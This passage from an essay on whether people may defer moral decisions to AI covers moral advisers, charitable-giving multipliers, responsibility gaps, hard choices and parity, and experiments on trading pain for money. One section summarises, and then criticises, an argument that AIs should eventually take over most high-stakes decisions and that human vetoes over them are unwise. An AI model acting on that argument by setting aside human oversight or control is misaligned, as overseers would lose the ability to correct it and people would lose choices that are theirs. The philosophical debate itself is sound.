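Knutzen thinks it matters how long the deference lasts. Someone who learns from a friend how far arctic foxes range can reasonably still believe it on the friend's word twenty years later. But it would be disappointing if, after twenty years, her friend's word were still her only reason for thinking it wrong to hunt the foxes to extinction. On this view, deference best suits urgent decisions, and a person should think the matter through later if she can. A donor decides what to do with her income every year, so she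 has plenty of time to learn why the answer is right.

### An adviser that starts from the user's values

In 2018 Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an *artificial moral adviser*, a program that would help people act on their own moral values. The user supplies principles and says how important each one is. The program gathers the relevant facts and recommends the option that best fits those principles. It could process far more information than a person can, and it wouldn't overlook a principle as people do through fatigue or haste.

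Giubilini and Savulescu compared their adviser with the ideal observer that Roderick Firth described in 1952. Firth's observer is a hypothetical being who knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine everyone's experiences, and is impartial, calm and consistent. On his theory, an act is right if such an observer would approve of it, whoever is asking. The artificial adviser is meant to share the observer's knowledge and consistency but start from its user's values, so two people could ask the same question and get different recommendations. It would be much like Howell's priest with his moral calculations, so relying on it is less troubling than adopting somebody else's values.

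Suppose that Omar, a dentist who earns $90,000 a year after tax, asks an AI program how much he should give away. A charity can pass his money to people who live on $1,000 a year. The program assumes that an extra dollar does half as much good for someone who is twice as rich. A dollar therefore does ninety times as much good for one of the recipients as for Omar. If he gave away $40,000, the next dollar would do only fifty times as much good for them, because he would be poorer and miss it more.

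The program also needs a multiplier, *M*, for Omar. He must keep giving until a dollar does only *M* times as much good for the recipients as for him. At that point he has *M* × $1,000 left.

| Omar's multiplier (*M*) | He keeps | He gives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $89,000 |
| 10 | $10,000 | $80,000 |
| 30 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| 80 | $80,000 | $10,000 |
| 90 or more | $90,000 | $0 |

Each row is correct if its multiplier is correct, but the multiplier is what Omar wanted to know. If he enters 80 because he was already planning to give about $10,000, the program will recommend giving $10,000. He may then feel more confident in his plan, although the program has added no evidence for it. The risk is greater if the program infers his values from his past spending and he never sees the number, because he may mistake his own habits for independent advice.

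Omar could still use the program to find out which charities work and to look for conflicts among his beliefs. If he also thinks that a passer-by must ruin a $5,000 watch to save a drowning child, and the program finds a charity that saves a child for every $5,000 it receives, it could raise the question of why he would stop at $10,000, which a friend might be too polite to ask. He might decide to give more, or he might answer that there is a special duty of rescue, as Woollard argues.

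If the program's makers chose the multiplier themselves, its answer wouldn't depend on what Omar already thought. But then he would be deferring to them about a basic value, on a question that divides experts. Sliwa thinks nobody should settle controversial questions by deferring. Her analogy is a painting that some distinguished experts attribute to Monet and others call a fake. The owner has no good reason to trust whichever expert he happens to ask. Similarly, another company's program might use a multiplier of 10 and tell Omar to give away $80,000, and he would have no independent way to tell which company was right.

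### The case for delegating the decision

A machine could at least treat everyone alike. Omar may be generous after a good week and mean after a bad one, but a program could use the same multiplier every time, for him and for his neighbours. This is fairer only if the multiplier is roughly right, since a bad one would lead the program to misjudge everybody. The program also lacks Omar's motive for setting the amount low, which is that he has a holiday to pay for. But the company that sells it may have a motive to tell customers what they want to hear, because they can buy a different adviser.

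Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, goes much further and argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions for humanity. Forethought, a research organisation, published the essay in its newsletter as a personal guest post by a utilitarian visiting scholar. Bentham's Bulldog expects that AIs could become more virtuous than people, reason much better, and decide fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. In this view, AIs should think carefully about ethics and change their values when they find good reasons to, rather than simply apply the values people hold today, because nearly every past society made terrible moral mistakes and ours probably does too.

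The essay sets conditions for handing decisions over to AIs. People should first have strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly pursuing other aims. That evidence might be good behaviour when the AIs have a chance to misbehave, or research that reveals their motives. The AIs should be very good at moral philosophy and willing to revise their values, but otherwise stable in what they want, which the author says current systems are not. Before they take over most decisions, they should be far more intelligent than people and have proved themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company.

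The essay compares letting humans keep a veto over a machine's moral advice to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. People would be likely to use the veto just when the advice mattered most. The essay also points out that people who conclude they ought to give most of their money to charity rarely do, so better advice might change very little.

This last argument works only if their refusal is a mistake. If Ruth has a prerogative to stay at home, a machine that sent her abroad would take away a choice that belonged to her. The essay answers a related worry, that people would lose their political power, by saying that AIs with better moral judgement than ours would know if it was best to let people decide for themselves. That may be true, but people would then have to trust the machines about the limits of the machines' own power. The author wants humans to have a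 legal way to take back control if the handover happens early, and suggests that governments could require the leading companies' AIs to agree on a plan. Requiring agreement would make it harder for one company to promote its own interests, but it would offer less protection against an error that all the systems had learned from similar training.

The comparison with Carlsen also helps less than it seems to, because anyone who knows the rules can see who won a chess game, but no such test exists for a judgement about Ruth. The essay suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. But Kagan and Kamm might both be impressed by a system's arguments and still disagree about whether it was right to let Ruth stay. The essay acknowledges that ethical answers are harder to verify than answers in many other fields, and leaves the problem to a later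 piece.

The author thinks the stakes outweigh these worries, because the future might contain so many digital minds that handing over decisions would benefit billions of beings for each human who lost a say. This will appeal to consequentialists. But anyone who thinks Sally may not take Joe's kidney, even if she needs it much more than he does, already believes that a larger total benefit doesn't always give one party the right to decide for another.

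### What a machine might lack

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that machines cannot match human moral judgement. They were writing about autonomous weapons, but their argument applies more widely. They held that nobody can write down moral judgement as a complete list of rules, because a good judge notices features of a situation that no list covers. A machine that can only follow rules will therefore sometimes go wrong. Attempts to state a multiplier had this problem, since each repair to the formula created a new case it handled badly.

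Programs that learn from examples weaken this objection, because nobody has to write out the rules for them. Purves and his colleagues could reply that such a program still runs on an algorithm. But people also learn moral judgement largely from examples, and it isn't obvious why a machine could never do the same.

Their other objection is that even a machine that always gave the right answer would not act for moral reasons. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but doesn't care about the people those laws protect. This objection seems more serious for a machine that decides than for one that advises. Doctors learn from medical textbooks, which don't care about patients either. But Hills's account suggests one way it could matter for advice. A wise friend at least understands why the act is right, whereas if a person defers to a machine that understands nothing,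 perhaps nobody involved in the decision does.

In his 2021 article "Why Machines Cannot Be Moral", Robert Sparrow argued that machines lack the standing to make moral claims. He held that a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person, and that the force of a claim about it depends partly on how the speaker has lived. If a woman who gave a kidney to a stranger tells someone else that he ought to do the same, her own donation gives her words a weight that a program's could not have.

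This explains why it would be offensive for a machine to reproach Joe for refusing, but it doesn't show that the machine would be wrong. If a rich man who gives nothing to charity tells Omar to give more, Omar can call him a hypocrite but still has to answer his argument. Standing seems to matter more for urging or blaming people than for telling them about facts or reasons.

Some religious bodies have also objected to letting machines decide. Pope Francis told G7 leaders in June 2024 that a machine can choose between options but only a human being can decide in the heart. He warned that people would have no hope if they lost the ability to make decisions about their own lives. *Antiqua et Nova*, a document that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, says that between a human and a machine, only the human is truly a moral agent, who acts freely and accepts the consequences. A 2019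 evangelical statement of principles, organised by the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, denies that people can hand their moral accountability to AI, because God will judge only human beings, including for the tools they make. People who don't share these beliefs can still accept that whoever makes a decision about somebody else's life should be able to answer for it, and it is not clear how a machine could.

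### When nobody is responsible

When an ordinary machine causes harm, people usually blame whoever designed or controlled it. Andreas Matthias argued that this no longer works for machines that learn from experience, because nobody fully controls what they will do. The result is a *responsibility gap*. If a hospital's program gives the last ventilator to the wrong patient, there may be nobody to blame, explain the decision or pay compensation. It may also have been nobody's duty to prevent the mistake.

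Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome, whereas most writers on the subject want to close them or deny that they exist. His argument is about tragic choices, in which a person has two obligations and must fail in one of them. For example, a doctor may be able to save either a patient of 80 or a patient of 50. Even if it is better to save the younger one, the doctor may always feel that she failed the other. Danaher follows Bernard Williams in comparing this to a conflict between desires. A man who chooses a holiday in Aruba over a summer in New York may go on wishing he had seen New York, whereas his belief that he got married on a Friday disappears when he finds out that he didn't.

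People facing a tragic choice may pretend it isn't tragic, make it and live with the guilt, or pass it to someone else. Passing it on often just moves the distress, as when Facebook pays moderators to look at traumatic material so that users don't have to. Danaher argues that present-day machines don't suffer, so a hospital could give them such choices without burdening another person. This helps only if people also accept that nobody is responsible for the result, because a doctor who still blames herself for what the program chose is no better off.

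Ezio Di Nucci objects that people can't get rid of responsibility by delegating. In a case based on his, hospital managers let a program divide their budget, and the result is bad. They would have been responsible if they had divided the money themselves, so he does not see why using a program should excuse them. Danaher answers that it can be right to delegate a decision even if the decision turns out to be troubling. Two farmers who disagree about a field may do well to let an arbitrator divide it, and they aren't to blame for how he does it. Danaher adds that it is often unfair to hold anyone responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice.

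That second answer weakens his case for machines. If it is unfair to blame the doctor, her hospital could stop blaming her and let her keep making the decision. Danaher thinks the habit of blame is very strong and that machines might help break it. He may be right, but people might just as easily blame the doctor for trusting a program.

Danaher limits his proposal to tragic choices and to systems that are reliable and take account of what is at stake on each side. He warns that people who delegate too often may lose the ability to make moral decisions through lack of practice, and that companies could abuse the idea. After advertisers were able to target antisemitic users on Facebook, the company pointed to the complexity of its algorithm, though it controlled the algorithm and made money from the advertisements. Danaher wants people to discuss openly whether a choice is really tragic before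 they delegate it, and suggests that insurance funds could compensate anyone the machine harms. But the managers who would otherwise have to answer for a decision have the most to gain from calling it tragic.

He also suggests that it may sometimes be better if a system doesn't reveal how it weighed the competing claims, since knowing this brings back some of the distress. Withholding the reasoning might comfort the doctor, but it is much harder to justify to the family of the patient who died, who could not find out whether the program had made a mistake.

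The doctor's decision is tragic in a way Omar's is not, because she can't save both patients, while he could give more and would prefer not to. If he lets a program choose the amount so that he won't feel responsible, he is like a woman Sliwa describes, who asks her mother to make her hard moral decisions and then blames her mother when they go wrong.

### Reasons to examine and verdicts to trust

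Hills distinguishes between taking moral advice, which a person examines and may reject, and trusting moral testimony, which the person simply believes. Sliwa doubts that the distinction is so clear. If a trusted doctor told a patient to cure a headache with a spoonful of cyanide, the patient should stop and think, so even testimony needs some checking. A person who suspects that she is biased may also have good reason to take advice without examining it further, since she would examine it with the same bias.

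Omar faces both dangers. If he accepts whatever the program tells him, he won't notice a bad multiplier. If he examines its reasoning, he may reject the parts that would be expensive for him. As a safeguard, he could ask whether he would accept the same argument about a colleague who earns as much as he does.

He can only do this if the program shows him its reasoning. Suppose it shows him its estimate of how much good a dollar does for each side and the multiplier it used. He can change either one, see how the amount changes, and look for a reason to prefer one multiplier to another. If he finds a reason, he believes the answer because of it and is no longer deferring to the program. He will still take some facts on trust, such as how many people a charity helps, but he does the same when he reads a medical report.

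If the program tells Omar to give $60,000 without explaining why, its record is his only reason to trust it. A record is good evidence when people can agree on which past answers were right, but they often can't agree on how much people must sacrifice. A program that had only ever told people to save drowning children would have a perfect record, but that record would give Omar little reason to trust the $60,000 figure.

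Showing the reasons helps only if someone reads them. Danaher cites studies of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation to save effort. Omar might examine the program's argument carefully in the first year, glance at it in the second, and by the fifth pay the amount it recommends without reading the argument. The abilities Hills describes need practice, so by then he might also be less able to notice if the program had gone wrong. He could write down his own figure and his reasons for it each year before he looks at the program's.

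If Sam has only seconds to decide about the child in the lake, he should do what a reliable adviser tells him and think about the reasons later. Ruth has months to decide whether to go abroad, so she can ask a machine how many people she would save, and ask for the best argument on each side. If she understands both arguments and still finds neither option better, a more reliable judge might be unable to settle the matter, because there might be no right answer.

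## Are some of these choices beyond calculation?

During the Second World War, a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother, who had already lost another son to the war. Suppose a machine could tell him exactly how much he would contribute to the fight and how miserable his mother would be without him. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) thinks the student could know all this and still find neither option better. If so, a more reliable adviser could not find the right answer for him, because there would be none. Ruth might be in the same position even after understanding every argument for going abroad and for staying.

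### Testing for a tie

Someone who finds neither option better might suppose that they are equally good. Philosophers test this by slightly improving one of them. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, describes a diner who tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and finds that neither tastes better to her. She then adds whipped cream to the pie. If the pie and the sorbet had been equally good, the improved pie would now have to be better than the sorbet, just as a gram added to one side of a balanced scale tips it. But she may still find neither better. With *A* for the pie, *B* for the sorbet and *A*+ for the pie with cream, the argument runs:

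1. *A* is neither better nor worse than *B*.
2. *A*+ is better than *A*.
3. *A*+ is not better than *B*.
4. If *A* and *B* were equally good, anything better than *A* would also be better than *B*, which contradicts step 3.
5. So *A* is not better than *B*, worse than *B* or equally good.

In *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, Kozlovski (2023) applies the test to someone choosing between working as a musician and as an accountant. Another $500 a year would improve the accounting job without necessarily making it better than the music. A large improvement, such as having to work only ten hours a week, could still make accounting the better choice.

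The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) calls values incommensurable when they have no common measure. This is not enough to explain the cases above, because a choice between such values can be easy. No unit measures both a slice of pie and a lifetime's achievement, but everyone knows which adds more to a person's life. Wang instead calls two options incommensurable when one is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to the other. Chang and Wang both call choices between such options *hard choices*.

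In *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, Laitinen and Sahlgren retell Chang's best-known argument that the options in a hard choice can be compared. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems to have been more creative than the other, and they don't seem exactly equal. But Michelangelo was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad composer. So people can compare a sculptor with a composer, and it would be strange if they lost this ability just because the composer was good.

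Chang concludes that two options can stand in a fourth relation, *parity*. She describes each relation by asking whether the difference between the options favours one of them, and whether that difference is greater than zero:

| Relation | Does the difference favour one option? | Is it greater than zero? |
|---|---|---|
| One is better | Yes | Yes |
| They are equally good | No | No |
| They are on a par | No | Yes |

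Options on a par are very different in kind but roughly as good as each other overall. Two student essays might both deserve a B, one original but poorly developed, the other solid but repeating the lectures. Parity differs from equality because two options can both be on a par with a third even when one is better than the other. For example, pie with cream and plain pie can both be on a par with sorbet, even though pie with cream is better than plain pie.

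### Commitment

A person can reasonably flip a coin between two equally good options, but Chang thinks parity calls for commitment. Most reasons come from facts outside the person's will, such as how well a job pays, and Chang calls these *given reasons*. When given reasons are on a par, a person can create a further reason by committing to something one of the options offers. Someone torn between law and philosophy can commit to the financial security of law, and she may then have most reason to become a lawyer. Another person in the same position can commit to the excitement of philosophy. Neither makes a mistake, and each helps determine what kind of person she is.

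People can also *drift* into an option because it is easiest or because it pleases their parents. Chang suspects that law schools are full of drifters. She doesn't think drifting is irrational, since the given reasons don't count against either option, but a drifter doesn't use her power to shape her own reasons.

Unlike a promise, a commitment of this kind doesn't need anyone else's acceptance, and the person can withdraw it a moment later, so it is hard to see how firmly it could guide someone through ten years of difficult work. Laitinen and Sahlgren add that commitments may only postpone the problem. A person who has committed to law over philosophy may later face another hard choice, between law and a better post in philosophy.

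Chang's limit on this power matters more for questions of sacrifice. A person can create reasons only within the constraints that her given reasons set, so she can't give herself a reason to commit murder just by willing it. Ruth could give herself most reason to stay by committing to her choir, but only if the two hundred lives had not already settled the question.

### Returning the choice to a person

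In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that designers make machines recognise hard choices. She does not want to stop machines from making decisions for people. She points out that banks have for years let algorithms decide who gets a mortgage, and she expects such systems to spread. She thinks a machine may flip a coin if it is uncertain or if its options cannot be compared, but that parity itself never justifies a coin flip. According to Wang, she wants the machine to stop when it meets a hard choice and wait for a person to decide.

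Her team at Oxford is trying this out. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project that uses simplified models. A recruitment system, for example, would flag a hard choice between two applicants, and the hiring committee would say which values matter most for the job. Their answer would settle the case and change how the algorithm handles later ones. The team is also developing a prototype app that uses language models to help someone decide whether a personal choice is hard, go through the values at stake and perhaps make a commitment. Ruth could use an app like this and still make the decision herself.

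In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, the interviewer suggested that machines without this ability would still do well in easy cases, which are the majority. Chang replied by comparing the machines to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. None of their choices need be bad, but a child who always followed them would become the person the parents wanted. The comparison explains well what someone could lose by letting a machine settle every hard choice, but it doesn't show that the machine would get the easy cases wrong.

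Kozlovski makes a similar point by comparing ordinary decisions to detective work and hard choices to writing the next line of one's life story. An algorithm could pick a line, but then the person would not be its author. The comparison suits Ruth's career better than a hiring decision, since in hiring it is the applicants whose lives will change. The applicants might even prefer a coin flip, which gives each of them the same chance, to a committee that decides what it values after seeing their names.

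A person who receives a flagged choice may also decide no better than a coin toss. A tired manager could pick the first name on the list, which Chang would call drifting. Laitinen and Sahlgren wonder whether a robot could treat every option in a hard choice as good enough and pick one. Wang thinks this is fine for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but not for a choice like the student's. Returning a choice to a person gives her the chance to commit herself. Whether that is worth the delay depends on how much the choice matters to her and whether she will take that chance.

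### Why an optimiser has trouble

A program that chooses by optimising needs some measure of which option is best. When it has several aims, programmers often use *scalarisation*, which means giving each aim a weight and adding up the weighted results to get one score.

Suppose a programmer rates the student's options from 0 to 10 on his mother's welfare and on the fight against the Nazis. Staying gets 8 and 1, and joining gets 2 and 6. If *w* is the weight on his mother's welfare and 1 − *w* is the weight on the fight, the scores are:

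- staying: 8*w* + 1(1 − *w*) = 1 + 7*w*
- joining: 2*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 − 4*w*

With *w* = 0.5, staying wins by 4.5 to 4. With *w* = 0.4, joining wins by 4.4 to 3.8. The options tie only when *w* is exactly 5/11, and then the slightest improvement to either would make it win. Whatever the weight, the program finds a winner or a tie, so it can never reach the diner's result with her pie and sorbet. Wang explains that using a single score presupposes *completeness*, the assumption that for any two options either one is better or they are equal, which fails in a hard choice.

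Programmers can avoid weights by using *Pareto optimisation*, which removes only dominated options. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Neither of the student's options dominates the other, so the program lists both. But Wang points out that it would also list both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, because the cake is better in one respect. And it would list both three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, even for a shopper who liked the two bundles equally. The list alone therefore doesn't show whether a choice is hard, easy or a tie.

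A program's uncertainty is no better a guide to whether a choice is hard. It may give each of two options a 50 per cent chance of being right because the choice is hard, because the options are equally good, or because information is missing.

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this is a problem for machine learning in general, because training requires a function that reduces success to a single number. He also doubts the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines learn what people value by watching what they choose. If Alice picks the pie over the sorbet, the machine will infer that she thinks the pie is at least as good. But she may have found them on a par and committed to the pie only when she chose it, in which case there was no earlier ranking for the machine to discover.

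Goodman's main example is a program that recommends job applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in one group are qualified and 20 of 100 in another. A program that recommends exactly the qualified people treats qualified applicants in both groups alike, yet it recommends 50 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other. That is fair under only some definitions of fairness. Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues proved that several attractive definitions generally cannot all hold at once. Goodman concludes that they are on a par and that only people can commit to one. But the proof shows only that the definitions conflict, and they may not be on a par, since one might be better for hiring and another for sentencing.

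### Wang's two problems

Wang describes two things people can do with hard choices that he thinks current AI agents can't. People can *identify* a hard choice, telling it apart from a tie and from a choice with a clear winner. They can also often *resolve* it, which for Wang means coming to prefer one option by thinking it over, without learning any new facts.

He argues that the failure to identify hard choices causes three harms. First, it blocks attempts to give machines several human values at once. Even if every ethics expert agreed that fairness and efficiency both matter, and that no exact ratio between them is correct, a machine with one fixed ratio would treat a choice they all considered hard as settled. The second harm is distrust. People would think something was wrong with Sartre's student if he had found his choice easy, and they may hesitate to let a machine decide for them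 if it never identifies a choice as hard. The third is unreliable training data. Someone who books a trip to Lisbon may have preferred it all along, picked it at random or talked herself into it, but the record of her booking is the same in each case.

The first harm seems the most serious, because a machine could act on false precision thousands of times. Distrust matters less if the machine's decisions are good. Wang acknowledges that people have long relied on ordinary computer programs that couldn't identify hard choices either, though those programs usually did narrower jobs under closer supervision.

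This is one of his complaints about Chang and Goodman. He thinks they don't explain why a machine must recognise hard choices when nobody asked this of older software. He also says they don't specify which kinds of AI they mean, overlook advanced language models, and apply a theory about responding to reasons to systems that, in his view, don't respond to reasons. Finally, he says they offer nothing constructive. That is too harsh on Chang, who proposed that machines return hard choices to people and whose team is now building models that do so.

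Wang's doubts about Chang's proposal are more practical. A self-driving car may face many hard choices about how to distribute risk, and a driver who had to take over for each one would be less safe. The same goes for automated trading and some uses in medicine and war. He thinks identifying hard choices is most useful where decisions are infrequent and there is time to think. Ruth's decision is like that, so his objection doesn't apply to it.

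Language models complicate his argument, because an advanced one, told about the student's situation, will probably say that the choice is hard and explain why. Wang answers that the model is predicting text and playing the part of someone who decides, without weighing any aims of its own. He accepts that a model could in theory learn to predict which choices people find hard, but doubts that anyone could collect the data. Most people don't distinguish a hard choice from a tie or from uncertainty, and a few trained philosophers would not represent everyone else. Researchers have measured how often language models are indecisive, but indecision alone doesn't show that a model has made this distinction.

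When a model gives advice, it may not matter whether it weighs anything. If careful people would find neither option better, Ruth would benefit from learning that, however the model reached the conclusion. A better reason for caution is that it is difficult to check whether the conclusion is correct.

Wang also sketches a way for an optimiser to identify hard choices. He borrows an idea from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a torn person to a jury whose members each rank the options in a permissible way. A machine could contain several scoring models with slightly different weights. If every model scores the same option highest, the machine ranks that option first. If the top option differs between models, the machine labels the choice hard.

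In the student's case, one model might use *w* = 0.4 and another *w* = 0.5. The first scores joining higher and the second scores staying higher, so the choice is hard. If joining's rating on the fight against the Nazis rises from 6 to 6.2, the second model still scores staying higher, by 4.5 to 4.1, and the models still disagree, as the small-improvement test requires. If the rating rises to 8, both models score joining higher. Wang has not built such a system and expects it would be slower and more expensive than a single model.

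Even if it worked, the machine would still have to make the choice or leave it to somebody else. Wang thinks that deciding to fight after long thought would remake the student in a way that a coin flip could not. Some programs can adjust their own goals a little, but only by methods that people designed for their own purposes. People also change their aims using capacities they did not choose, so the difference may be smaller than Wang suggests. He can reply that nobody designed those capacities to serve someone else.

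He is undecided about whether to build machines that could do this. A machine that revised its own aims might end up working against human aims and would be harder to understand, and perhaps people should keep some choices for themselves. On the other hand, sometimes nobody is available to decide and a random pick seems wrong. Wang adds that if AI agents can ever be accountable, picking at random would make them less so, because the result would not come from their own aims. Danaher, who welcomes some gaps in responsibility, might see that as a reason to pick at random.

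### Is it only ignorance?

A minority of philosophers think that one option is always better or the two are exactly equal, and that hard choices are hard only because people don't know which is true. Chang replies that people are sometimes the authority on what matters. A patient who must choose between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches may judge that neither would hurt more overall, and there is no hidden fact about her pain to discover. Chang also argues that people can be certain enough to act without proof. Someone fairly sure she turned off the kitchen light need not go home to check, and she can be just as sure that neither of two careers is better.

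Neither reply works as well for Ruth. She knows how much she would miss her choir, but that doesn't make her an authority on how much two hundred lives should count against it. Chang also accepts that people need more confidence when more is at stake. For example, a parent who is fairly sure she didn't leave her baby in a hot car should still go back and check. By that standard, Ruth would have to be very sure that neither option was better before she stopped looking for an answer.

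This affects what the machine should do. If the choice is hard in Chang's sense, the machine has no better answer than Ruth, so nothing is lost by returning the choice to her. If there is a right answer and Ruth just doesn't know it, a machine with better moral judgement might find it, and returning the choice would leave it to the person more likely to get it wrong.

### One's own good against other people's

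Both of the student's options serve somebody other than himself, while Ruth must weigh her own life against other people's. Sidgwick thought reason could not settle conflicts like Ruth's. Chang, in *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being*, answers with a case that looks easy. A runner near the end of a marathon has more reason to stop and save a drowning stranger than to win. Chang compares this to a hiring committee choosing between a very original philosopher who knows little history and an unoriginal one who knows slightly more. The committee can weigh originality against historical knowledge because both are parts of philosophical talent. Chang thinks the runner's success and the stranger's life are likewise parts of some wider value that has no name.

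Anyone who accepts that the runner's choice is easy, which an egoist would deny, agrees that people can sometimes weigh their own good against other people's. Many choices about everyday sacrifices seem just as easy. The passer-by must ruin her clothes, for example, and hardly anyone would require her to lose both legs to save a stranger's hat.

Between such cases there may be a range where neither option is better. If Ruth is torn about going to save 200 people, she would probably also be torn about 201, so a small improvement doesn't seem to settle the choice. But one more life also wouldn't settle it for someone who hadn't worked out the right multiplier, so the test works only if Ruth is confident that going to save 201 people is not better than staying.

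The range is wider on some moral theories than on others. For a consequentialist, two hundred lives outweigh Ruth's loss so heavily that her choice is easy. Wang says that pure utilitarians are supposed to face no hard choices, though if two desserts can be on a par in the pleasure they give, even utilitarians will face a few. For someone who thinks Ruth has a prerogative, parity might explain why she may either go or stay, but it doesn't fully explain why people would admire her for going, since they think going is morally better. A defender of parity can say that the options are on a par only when Ruth's own good counts alongside the moral reasons. Parfit explained her freedom in a similar way, and Hurka's doubt about relying on imprecise reasons applies to both accounts.

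Omar's choice about how much to give might also be hard only within a certain range. Perhaps giving $10,000 and giving $20,000 are on a par for him, while giving nothing is clearly worse than either. He could then commit to either amount without having to show that it was the only correct one.

A machine that returned hard choices to people would need these limits specified. Suppose it contained several models like the ones Wang describes, each with a different multiplier. On the earlier figures, Ruth may stay only if the multiplier is at least 2,000. If the multipliers ranged from 10 to 1,000, all the models would imply that she must go. If they ranged from 10 to 3,000, the models would give different answers, and the machine would leave the choice to her. Singer would presumably object to the wider range and Kamm to the narrower one, so somebody would have to settle their dispute before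 the machine could classify Ruth's choice as hard or not.

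## How do people draw the line, and how do they treat machines that draw it?

Singer and Kamm would put different multipliers into such a machine. Its makers might instead try to find out what multiplier ordinary people use when they have something to lose. Psychologists have run experiments roughly like this, mostly with small sums of money and painful electric shocks. In the best-known experiment, people seemed to give a stranger's pain more weight than their own.

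### Shocks for money

*Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2014) reports the experiment, and the University of Oxford's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others* describes the method. The researchers paired 160 adults as "deciders" and "receivers" who didn't know each other's identity. They gave everyone mildly painful shocks, matched to what that person could tolerate. Each decider then sat alone at a computer and made at least 150 choices, such as whether to accept seven shocks and £10 or ten shocks and £15, knowing that the choices would stay secret. The decider always got the money, but in half the choices the receiver would get the shocks instead of the decider. At the end, the researchers carried out one of the choices.

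On average, deciders gave up 20p per shock to spare themselves and 40p per shock to spare the receiver. To accept extra shocks, they wanted 30p each for their own and 50p each for the receiver's. Researchers call this pattern *hyperaltruism*. If a stranger's shock counts for twice as much as one's own, the multiplier is one half, lower than even a consequentialist would set it.

Later experiments also found that people were more willing to give up money to spare others from shocks than to spare themselves, though the effect was not always as strong. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, people who had taken a placebo paid about 10p more per shock to spare others than to spare themselves. Citalopram, an antidepressant, made people more reluctant to accept shocks for themselves or for others. In *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers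 of Affective Sensitivity*, participants only imagined the shocks and the money. They chose the option with fewer shocks and less money 46 per cent of the time when the shocks were for another person and 37 per cent of the time when the shocks were for themselves.

The decider could give up only money, so it doesn't follow that she would take two shocks to spare a stranger one. Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017) came closer to testing personal sacrifice in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*. They offered 63 people various sums of money in return for shocks of various strengths, and varied who would get the money and who would get the shocks. Participants accepted fewer offers when a stranger would get the shocks and they would keep the money than when they would get both, much as Crockett and colleagues had found. But they accepted the fewest when they would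 get the shocks and the stranger would get the money. Over the whole experiment, they collected more money and less pain for themselves than for the strangers.

Volz and colleagues also found no correlation between how reluctant people were to hurt a stranger and how willing they were to suffer for one. A participant might turn down a lot of money to spare someone pain, then refuse even a modest shock that would earn that person money.

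This fits the common view that people have a strong duty not to harm others and a weaker one to benefit them. Ruth's choice is more like taking the shocks herself, although the people she helped would gain their lives rather than a few pounds. When Crockett's participants could give some of their winnings to charity at the end, they gave only 20 per cent on average.

However, a duty not to harm may not be the whole explanation. In one of Volz's conditions, the stranger got both the shocks and the money, so participants had nothing to gain. They were still about as cautious as when they would profit from the stranger's pain. Perhaps people are careful with somebody else's pain because they can't tell how bad it is. But the difference between the two conditions narrowly missed statistical significance, and the study had only 63 participants, so this comparison is weak evidence.

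*Social discounting of pain* tested how people trade their own pain against another person's. Participants chose which of the two would suffer. The more severe option was the participant's own pain in half the choices and the other person's in the rest, so someone who cared equally about both would choose pain for the other person half the time. Participants did so in 40 per cent of choices when the other person was the one they felt closest to, 50 per cent for the fifth closest and 57 per cent for the forty-fifth. They therefore put their closest friend or relative ahead of themselves, and themselves ahead of a distant acquaintance. A programmer who estimated the multiplier from behaviour would get a number below one from Crockett's experiment and, for anyone but close friends and family, a number above one from this experiment.

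The wording of the choice can matter too. *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* compared choices in which people gained money with choices in which they lost it. The extra concern for strangers nearly disappeared when people stood to lose money, and a dose of the hormone oxytocin restored it. This complicates inferring a moral limit from people's choices, because Ruth's sacrifice is equally large whether she thinks of it as losing three quarters of her salary or as passing up a chance to earn it.

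In *Social redistribution of pain and money*, Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2015) let people divide pain, and separately money, between themselves and others. On average, participants tried to make the shares equal, and each further step away from equality bothered them more than the last. This result looks more like a rule that philosophers have proposed, since a multiplier that rises with what a person has already given up would produce similar behaviour. Participants were also more generous about pain than about money.

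### Dilemmas that allow self-sacrifice

Most experiments on moral dilemmas leave out the option of sacrificing oneself. In the footbridge case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pushes a heavy man onto the tracks. The bystander is too light to stop the trolley with his own body. In *The Role of Self-Sacrifice in Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva, Iliev and colleagues (2015) asked people about a version in which he is heavy enough. Participants approved of his sacrificing himself more than of his pushing somebody else, although either choice would kill one person and save five.

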